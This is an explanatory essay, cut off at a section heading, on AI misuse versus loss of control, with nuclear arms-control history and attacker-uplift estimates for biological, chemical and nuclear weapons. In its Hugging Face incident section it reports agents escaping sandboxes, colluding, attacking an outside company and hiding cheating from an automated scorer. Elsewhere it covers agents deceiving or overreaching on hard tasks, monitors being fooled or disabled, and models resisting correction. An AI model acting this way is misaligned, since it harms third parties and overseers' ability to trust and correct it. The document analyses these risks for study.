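# AI misuse in weapons and security, and what nuclear arms control can teach about preventing it

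## Background: nuclear controls since 1945 and the basics of AI models

AI misuse occurs when a person, group or government deliberately uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system to cause harm. Examples include a criminal using AI to break into a hospital's computers and a government using it to hunt down dissidents. Researchers usually distinguish misuse from loss of control, which is harm from an AI system that acts in ways nobody in charge of it intended or can stop. Writers on misuse often borrow from nuclear policy, where governments have spent eighty years trying to limit who can obtain a dangerous technology. In that field, arms control means agreed limits between rivals on the kinds, numbers, testing or use of weapons, and nonproliferation means measures to stop weapons spreading to states or groups that lack them.

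### What a nuclear weapon requires

Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a working design and the parts to match, and a way to deliver the weapon to its target. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium whose atoms split when a slow neutron hits them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. If enough of the material is close enough together, this chain reaction ends in an explosion.

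The hard part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons, and they behave almost identically in chemical processes. An enrichment plant therefore has to separate the two by their very slight difference in mass, which is slow and expensive. Power reactors typically run on uranium with 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more, and weapons-grade uranium is usually at least 90 per cent uranium-235.

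Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors produce it by exposing uranium to neutrons, and it must then be extracted from the spent fuel. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

Up to the end of 1945, the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, spent roughly 21 times as much at the sites that produced its nuclear material as at the laboratory where scientists designed and assembled the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the spending at about $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, $390 million for Hanford, which made plutonium, and $74 million for Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory.

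Design has long been the lesser obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. In the spring of 1964, a handful of young physicists at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory set out to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) confirm that within three years they had a design for a "credible nuclear weapon". The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001), an extract from a 1998 guide, lists what else a builder must make or buy: explosives shaped to compress the core, circuits that fire them simultaneously and, in most designs, a source of neutrons to start the reaction. Iraq worked on these parts for several years before the 1991 Gulf War without success. Delivery by aircraft, ship or truck is comparatively easy, but a missile warhead is harder because it must fit in the nose cone and survive re-entry into the atmosphere.

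A nuclear bomb needs very little material compared with the world's stocks. For planning purposes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that a first bomb takes 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The Carnegie Endowment cites an estimate that a technically advanced state could manage with 5 kilograms of uranium or 3 kilograms of plutonium. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a world total of 565 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, including about 140 tonnes in weapons or available for them. If a thousandth of the total went missing, it would be enough for about seventy bombs at the IAEA's figure.

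Governments handle this risk in two ways, depending on who might take the material. The IAEA uses a system of accounting and inspections, called safeguards, to check that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. Each state is responsible for protecting the same material from thieves and terrorists. The IAEA helps when a government asks, but it has no legal authority over the guards and fences, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out. A group without a state's industry behind it would almost certainly have to steal or buy its material, so physical security matters more than inspections for stopping such a group.

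### Nuclear controls since 1945

The main steps came in this order:

- 1946: An American report by a committee under Dean Acheson and consultants under David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities and materials. Bernard Baruch took a version with fixed penalties to the United Nations that June, and by early 1947 it was a dead letter, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts.
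- 1953: President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The trade also hastened the spread of plants that could make bomb fuel, according to Carl Robichaud in the magazine *Asterisk*.
- 1957: The IAEA came into being. Eisenhower's programme had called for such an agency, as Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021) notes.
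- 1963: A year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline between the two governments. With Britain, they also banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- 1968: The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature, and it took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and those that had already tested them promise to pursue disarmament.
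- 1972: The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers and restricted defences against missiles.
- 1991: The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) went further and required cuts in long-range forces. As the Soviet Union broke up, the US Congress began paying to dismantle its weapons and to secure its nuclear stocks, a programme known as Nunn–Lugar after the two senators who sponsored it.
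- 2010: The United States and Russia signed New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Nine states have them today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly admit it. That is far fewer than well-informed people once expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, and a year after India's first test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that could follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic and security assistance.

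How much credit the treaties deserve for this is debatable. Robichaud thinks the main reason is that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. American and Soviet protection made the bomb less useful to their allies, while export controls and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made it harder and riskier to get. In its early years the NPT was, in Robichaud's phrase, "more signal than barrier", and France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were all outside it. Controls also limited the number of nuclear-armed states far more than the size of their arsenals. When the Cold War ended, the two superpowers still had some 57,000 weapons aimed at each other.

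### The treaties in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits, as the newspaper The Republic reported. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently never answered the offer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

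The expiry of New START left the two countries with neither a treaty nor an understanding limiting their strategic forces, for the first time since the early 1970s. Legally binding limits had lapsed before, although *After New START* (2026), an article on Military.com, describes the expiry as the first such gap in that time. The 1972 freeze on launchers ran out in 1977, its successor SALT II never entered into force, and for years the two sides kept roughly to limits that were not legally binding. Outsiders have also lost a source of data, because the two governments have stopped making the treaty declarations that Kristensen and Korda drew on for their estimates of deployed forces.

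In February there was still some hope of a quick repair. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking and work on a follow-on agreement. Ten months later there were no negotiations in any format, as Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin remarked that the statement would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball was unimpressed, with some reason. The same three countries,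 with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

The NPT is in a stronger legal position, as it remains in force and has 191 parties. Its members meet every five years to review it, and on 22 May 2026 the third consecutive review conference ended without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure largely to one sentence in the draft, that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards.

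Even an agreed text would have committed the nuclear powers to little. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons also disappeared between the first draft and the last. Members will not hold another review until 2031.

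The number of nuclear warheads available for use is growing again. The world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, about 130 more than a year earlier, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on missiles at high alert. The overall total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

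That growth makes it harder to rebuild the old system, which two superpowers designed for themselves. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War model can extend to three nuclear peers with unresolved disputes in several regions.

### How AI models are made, copied and run

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first.

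Training adjusts a model's weights. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this over trillions of fragments. Predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge about its subject, so grammar, facts, programming and chemistry all end up encoded in the weights. Developers then train the model on sample answers and graded attempts at problems, which teaches it to follow instructions, work through long tasks and refuse certain requests. The refusals also depend on the weights, so someone who has the weights can often remove the refusals with a little more training.

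Training and running AI models both take compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips or more, running in large data centres for weeks or months. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of that compute. Smaller models can run on an ordinary laptop, but a large model needs several high-end chips, and a company that serves millions of people or runs thousands of copies at once needs data centres for that too.

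Training a large AI model produces a file of weights that fills hundreds of gigabytes or more. Like any other file, it can be copied exactly while the original stays where it was. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

Developers release models in two main ways. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The company can then screen the requests, keep records, close an account or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Users can run such a model in private and retrain it as they like, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or withdraw it. Leading companies also have models they have not released in either form.

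As of December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and outsiders cannot download their weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail by some months. More than a billion people use AI. Besides answering questions, the leading models now work as agents. A user sets a goal and the model pursues it through many steps, writing and running programs, searching the web and operating other software, sometimes in large teams of copies. The models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors. In July 2026 leading technologists warned that "they could be close to automating AI research" (quoted in Kimball, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Arms Control Today,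 2026). They worried that development might then move too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems.

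## The argument that people who misuse AI are the main danger

The technologists who issued the July 2026 warning feared that people would lose control of AI. Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, is more worried about the people who will have it under control. Huemer makes the case in *I, for One, Welcome Our Robot Overlords*, a paper in the journal *AI & Society* (2025). The argument goes roughly like this:

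1. AI systems have no goals of their own.
2. When they fail, the failure looks like incompetence, not like plotting.
3. Attack is cheaper than defence.
4. AI puts great destructive power within reach of terrorists and of armies.
5. So misuse is a larger danger than AI that turns on humanity, and the remedies should include a treaty modelled on the NPT.

Huemer's conclusion compares misuse with loss of control, so Huemer has to be right about both. If loss of control is more likely than Huemer supposes, it could be the greater danger even if misuse is as bad as the paper suggests.

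### Whether AI systems have goals

Huemer defended the claim about goals at more length in an earlier blog essay, *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* The essay updates the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about whether computers understand anything. In Huemer's version, someone in a room has a book of 175 billion numbers and receives a sheet of numbers through a slot. The person multiplies and adds for about a million years, then passes another sheet out. The sheets encode a question to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer, but the person understands neither. A chatbot does the same arithmetic faster, so Huemer sees no good reason to think it has understanding or any other mental state.

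Huemer thinks an AI without real desires is unlikely to cause human extinction. A plan to kill everyone would have to counter everything people did to survive, and a program is very unlikely to produce such a plan because of a bug or an odd input.

That last step is the weak one, because a program can follow a narrow path without desiring anything in Huemer's sense. A commenter on the essay pointed out that AlphaZero, a chess program, acts to maximise its chance of winning whether or not it is conscious. Huemer's own example supports the commenter. He writes that AlphaZero would almost certainly beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player. Beating Carlsen also requires an answer to everything a resourceful opponent tries, and AlphaZero finds those answers by adding and multiplying. It does not find them by chance, because its training rewarded moves that led to wins.

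People who fear loss of control more than misuse start with what training rewards. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out their reasoning, drawing largely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up pursuing something slightly different. Russell compares this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Some intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping the objective unchanged, help with almost any objective. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It implies that a system with a faulty objective would resist its developers' attempts to correct it. If the system had by then improved itself far beyond human ability, it would probably succeed.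 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, has also written about AI "going rogue" in this way.

No link in that chain depends on consciousness, but some links have stronger evidence than others. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. That fits the worry about faulty objectives. A takeover would also require an agent to take egregious action to gain long-term power, but METR knew of no agent that had done so outside artificial scenarios.

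Huemer also argues that even if an AI had real desires, it would probably not want to kill people, and would probably fail if it tried. Humans are vastly smarter than ants but have not set out to exterminate them. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, reportedly had an IQ of 167 but could not get out of prison. Huemer expects that Magnus Carlsen would beat the chess program AlphaZero every time if it had to start without one of its knights, and that people will give themselves a similar head start over any AI they build.

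The comparison with ants is not very reassuring, because a builder who pours concrete over a nest has nothing against ants, and Bostrom and Russell have that kind of indifference in mind. The comparison with a prison is better, but it holds only while the AI is confined. Developers already give agents web access, programming tools and long tasks because this makes them more useful. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to give up the head start that Huemer relies on.

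The psychologist Steven Pinker responded in 2019 to the threat of an all-powerful malevolent computer with the advice "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can still make the decisive choices before there is a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. But they doubt that anyone could count on shutting it down afterwards, because it would be better than people at planning and persuasion.

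### The Hugging Face incident

Huemer uses the death of Elaine Herzberg to support the claim that AI failures look like incompetence. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit her as she walked a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her about six seconds earlier but did not recognise her as a person until too late, and the human backup driver was not watching. The car failed to brake, but it did not swerve or leave the road to reach her, as it might have if it had been carrying out a plan to hit her.

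In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents failed in a different way during a test of how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet and from other agents. Some of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight by the test's writers, and agents given those tasks began to look for ways to cheat.

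The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into passing them.

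Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew whose software was responsible, as Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about. The immediate consequences were limited, but the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

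This is hard to explain as incompetence alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others, some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the rest, and many worked on ways to hide their cheating from the scorer. If the agents were plotting, their target was the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the inquiry and summarised its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They also showed a good deal of incompetence, putting enormous effort into getting round a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

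METR's account has limits. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to read over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, although METR notes where it considered a redaction important. These limits cast little doubt on the main finding. The agents in July skilfully pursued a petty objective by means that nobody had authorised, and the victim was a company with no part in the test. Their behaviour fits neither of the possibilities Huemer allows for, an AI that blunders and an AI that schemes against humanity.

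### The reply that people were to blame

A defender of Huemer can answer that people built those agents, set them the task and failed to contain them. The record supports this. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that it had switched off certain safeguards so that the test would measure what the models could really do. Agents had already used the company's systems to communicate in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they caused an outage. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

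This settles who was responsible, but it does not support the claim that misuse is the main danger. Misuse is deliberate, and nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. The company gained little from the attack and received bad publicity. Its staff were careless with a system whose behaviour they had not foreseen, which is how people who worry about loss of control expect it to start.

Some critics widen the reply into a general argument that human failings are the real problem. Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of it from newspapers, interviews and blogs, and reconstructed it as what they call the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean limited knowledge, bias, recklessness, selfishness and the like, in individuals or in organisations. It can show up in the design of a technology, in its use or in its regulation. Slightly shortened, the argument is:

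1. AI poses a risk of human extinction only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that frailty is always necessary, because researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument can reply that failing to coordinate is a frailty too, and so is delegating research to AI without enough care. But if we can attribute every harm from a technology to frailty by tracing the decisions back far enough, the advice to reduce frailty is empty. It becomes useful only when someone names the particular failings that matter, and finding those may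 require the research on takeover that the argument's defenders dismiss.

In the July incident, for example, it is true that OpenAI should have been more careful, but saying so is of little use to an engineer. To know where to take care, the company needed to know that agents given impossible tasks might work together to cheat, which is a fact about how models behave. Its plan therefore includes changes to how it trains models and monitors their reasoning, as well as ordinary security work such as tighter limits on network access.

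Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may get only one attempt at managing a superintelligence, whereas with most technologies people learn from accidents. They also question whether people can overcome their failings well enough. Leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one camp must be badly wrong, which suggests that people may judge it poorly. They conclude that many serious risks shrink when people behave better, but that this is no reason to neglect the rest.

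### Attack, defence and access to destructive power

The other half of Huemer's case, about what people would do with powerful AI, is stronger. Huemer thinks humanity has been lucky that nuclear weapons are expensive and difficult to make, because if a cheap and widely available technology could wipe out the species, somebody would use it on purpose. Very few people are that malicious or deranged, but some certainly exist, whereas a killer computer is still hypothetical. Huemer's example is the jihadist group ISIS, which would not hesitate to use a technology that could kill every Jew in the world.

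Much of this argument depends on attack being easier than defence, which it often is. An attacker needs only one way in and can choose when and where to strike, so a defender has to guard every way in all the time. A nuclear weapon can destroy in seconds a city that took generations to build. But the balance varies a great deal. Once a software company has fixed a flaw, it can send the fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, and a vaccine protects people regardless of who released the germ.

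The physicist Michael Nielsen, quoted in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026), draws a comparison with fire. Societies dealt with fire by changing building materials, inspections and institutions rather than by making matches safe, and they did so through fire codes that are expensive and that many people dislike. So defence can work even when the means of attack cost almost nothing, if people pay for it beforehand. Huemer's premise is most likely to hold where no such defence exists yet, or where an attack would spread faster than anyone could respond.

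AI also helps terrorists and armies in different ways. A small group usually lacks expertise and skilled labour, and AI can supply some of both. Researchers call the extra ability that an attacker gains from AI uplift. It has to be measured separately for each weapon, and a group that wanted to build a uranium bomb would still need enriched uranium, which a chatbot's advice does not produce. A government with nuclear weapons can already destroy cities, so AI affects its destructive power less than its speed and the number of people it needs to carry out its orders.

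The Hugging Face incident is also relevant to this half of the argument, because it showed by accident what a group of 700 AI agents could do as a weapon. Nobody directed those agents, but a criminal or a government could direct the next group, and OpenAI warns that attackers may start using such groups.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further and argues that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, together with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than whether an AI "goes rogue". Nielsen thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. The argument resembles Huemer's, but Nielsen draws a conclusion from it that is awkward for AI companies, namely that much of the work on alignment, which aims to make AI do what people intend, also speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

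### Misuse, accident, loss of control and structural pressure

"Misuse or loss of control" is too short a list. At least two other things belong on it:

- Accident: the system fails at what people wanted from it, and nobody intended the harm. The Uber crash is an example.
- Structural pressure: competition or some other incentive pushes people into risks that each of them would rather avoid. A company may cut its testing short because a rival is about to release a model.

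Writers categorize AI risks differently. Swoboda and colleagues group accidents with misuse and contrast both with AI that pursues its own goals. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, treat the control problem and the dynamics of an AI race as separate reasons for concern. Structural pressure is a different kind of risk because a race between companies or armies does no damage by itself, but makes accidents, misuse and AI that pursues its own goals more likely.

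Real cases tend to fall under several of these headings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* (2026) records that the company first treated the July break-in mainly as a security problem and only later traced it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The episode began with an accident, in that the tasks were impossible. It only partly fits the definition of loss of control, since OpenAI could presumably have ended the test once it understood what was happening.

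Blake Richards and colleagues imagined a worse case in the magazine Noema in 2023, in which AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system behaved unexpectedly and killed millions of people. A government would have chosen to install the system, quite possibly because a rival had done so, and an error would have set it off. Huemer also sees a real risk that a computer error in a military system could start a war. That war would be an accident by the usual definitions, although every step before the error was a decision by people who wanted a weapon.

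The classification matters mainly because a safeguard against one danger may do nothing about another, or may even make it worse:

| Safeguard | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Screening customers and refusing dangerous requests | Hinders attackers as long as the developer hosts the model | Slight: nobody requested the attack on Hugging Face |
| Guarding model weights against theft | Keeps the model from criminals and foreign governments | Some: also makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
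| Sealing off test environments | Almost none | Contains agents that overreach |
| Training models to follow a user's wishes closely | Can make it worse, since attackers are users too | Reduces unauthorised actions |
| Monitoring what models do and the reasoning they write out | Catches some attackers | Catches some overreach |
| Repairing software, stockpiling vaccines and otherwise protecting likely victims | Helps against any attacker | Helps against AI attackers as well |

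Monitoring and protecting victims seem the most worthwhile measures, because they work even while people disagree about which danger is greater. Neither offers complete protection. METR found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

Huemer's proposed treaty addresses misuse. The NPT left nuclear weapons with the states that had already tested them, and an AI treaty modeled on it would leave the most capable models with the developers who have them now, including the one where the July incident began.

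### What would make one danger greater than the other

Risk specialists often calculate risk by multiplying three quantities. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes the formula as R = H × E × V, where H is the hazard (how likely the harmful event is), E is the exposure (the value of what is at stake), and V is the vulnerability (how badly the event would damage it). Benthall objects that "AI" is far too vague a name for a hazard. That objection is fair, and the formula is more useful when applied to misuse and loss of control separately.

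The danger of misuse depends heavily on how many people have the means. Suppose 1,000 people could build a catastrophic weapon and each has a one in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10 per cent. If AI raises the number of capable people to 10,000 and nothing else changes, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why Huemer can worry so much about a tiny minority. They also show why nonproliferation concentrates on how many people have the means, since governments can do little about how many want them.

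The risk of losing control of AI can't be calculated in the same way, because copies of a model are not independent. They share weights and therefore faults, and in July they also shared information. More than half of the agents that found one another joined the attack. Running a million copies of a model may add little risk if the model is well-behaved, but the copies could go wrong together if it is faulty. The risk therefore depends on how many different models developers build and how well they test each one, and only a few companies build and test frontier models.

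Misuse and loss of control also differ in severity. People who misuse AI can usually be deterred, arrested or outlived, and most attacks leave survivors who can prepare for the next one. Exceptions might include a highly contagious engineered disease or a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent. A superintelligence that escaped human control might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Someone who expects such a system soon can therefore consider loss of control the greater danger, even while expecting misuse to be far more common.

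People also disagree about the ranking because they are measuring different things. Benthall points out that mundane harms are far more likely, and if the measure is damage done in the next year or two, misuse probably ranks first. METR has found many cases of AI overreach but no real attempt to gain lasting power, which also supports Huemer's view for now. If the measure is the chance of extinction, the ranking depends almost entirely on how capable AI becomes and how soon, and experts disagree widely about both. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people would not simply notice a murderous AI and turn it off. By 2023 he saw an existential risk, but mainly from malicious users.

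The dispute has become heated. In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

The dispute is heated partly because some people believe that attention to one danger takes it away from the other. Richards and colleagues argued in Noema that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from military misuse, surveillance and disinformation. Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. Lawmakers had kept passing measures against deepfakes and other current harms while the debate about extinction grew. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about current harms might prioritize cleaning bias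 and toxicity out of training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

Huemer's ranking is therefore reasonable for the models that METR has examined, but it may not hold for more capable ones. The advances that would let a model guide a terrorist through a difficult project would also let it carry out long projects unsupervised.

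## Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons: what AI adds for an attacker

An attacker using a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon has to solve several very different problems, and failure at any one of them stops the attack. AI is good at solving some of these problems but nearly useless for others, so a model can provide extensive information about viruses and still add little to a terrorist's chance of success.

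### The stages of an attack

The stages are roughly these:

- Intent: someone decides to use such a weapon instead of a gun or a truck. AI matters little here, except that more people may try something that looks easier.
- Knowledge: the attacker learns what to make and how. Chatbots help most at this stage.
- Materials: the attacker gets the ingredients, equipment and workspace. AI can help find suppliers and deceive them, but it can't supply the goods.
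- Production: the attacker makes the material and turns it into a weapon. This takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down.
- Delivery: the weapon reaches its victims in a form that harms them. AI can help with planning, but weather and living organisms are unpredictable.

For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They concluded that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it most helps attackers who already have skills and resources. This conclusion rests on expert opinion rather than measurement, and the specialists were judging the models of 2025.

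Suppose, for illustration, that a group has decided to attack. It has a 0.5 chance of acquiring the knowledge, then a 0.2 chance of getting the materials, a 0.1 chance of producing the weapon and a 0.2 chance of delivering it. Its chance of completing all four stages is the product of these, 0.002, or one in 500. Doubling any one of the four chances doubles the total to 0.004.

AI has more room to improve some stages than others. The chance of success at the knowledge stage is already 0.5, so even a perfect tutor could only double the overall chance of success. Raising production from 0.1 to 0.8 would multiply it by eight. Modest help also compounds across stages. If AI made success at each stage one and a half times as likely, the overall chance would rise about fivefold.

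The expected number of successful attacks also depends on how many groups try. If 100 groups each have a 0.002 chance of success, the expected number is 0.2. If AI doubles each group's chance to 0.004 and leads 200 more groups to try, the expected number is 1.2, six times as many.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A group that tries production five times, with an independent 0.1 chance of success each time, has a 0.41 chance of succeeding at least once. So AI could make an attack more likely by making attempts quicker or cheaper, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

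### What terrorists have achieved so far

Terrorists have been much less successful at using biological, chemical and nuclear weapons than governments feared. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, reviews the record in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

The most instructive case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited scientists, made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the crowded Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing thirteen people.

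Other groups did no better. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who led operations against the network told Bergen that the blasts, rather than the chlorine, killed people. Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's, but the mustard gas it made between 2015 and 2017 was much less concentrated than what armies used in the First World War. Bergen also describes several militants who tried to make the poison ricin, none of whom managed to use it.

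A terrorist who can get guns has little reason to spend years on a laboratory project that will probably fail. The anthrax letters of October 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government biological weapons researcher who worked in highly secure laboratories. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub with semi-automatic weapons.

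The Aum cult had trained scientists but killed only thirteen people. Perhaps it didn't lack information, in which case a chatbot would have added little. Or it may have lacked someone experienced enough to work out what was going wrong, a role that a model trained on thousands of papers might partly fill.

Bergen thinks AI and gene editing could change the record. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. The viruses attack bacteria, not people, but Bergen sees the work as a new route to biological agents. In July the organisation Tech Against Terrorism reported the results of asking 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the organisation considered real help with making a weapon or planning an attack.

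Terrorists are using AI. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of Islamic State had come to train them in person, but none of this involved weapons of mass destruction.

Bergen's evidence for a change is mostly about knowledge and design, but the groups in the historical record failed mostly at production and delivery. Bergen accepts that making new viruses is still highly complex and needs special laboratories. Bergen also argues that the danger is more than hype because the warnings come from the heads of AI companies instead of politicians. That reason is weak because these executives, though they know their models well, benefit from a reputation for building powerful ones. Bergen's better argument is a warning from the strategist Thomas Schelling,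 who wrote about Pearl Harbor that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

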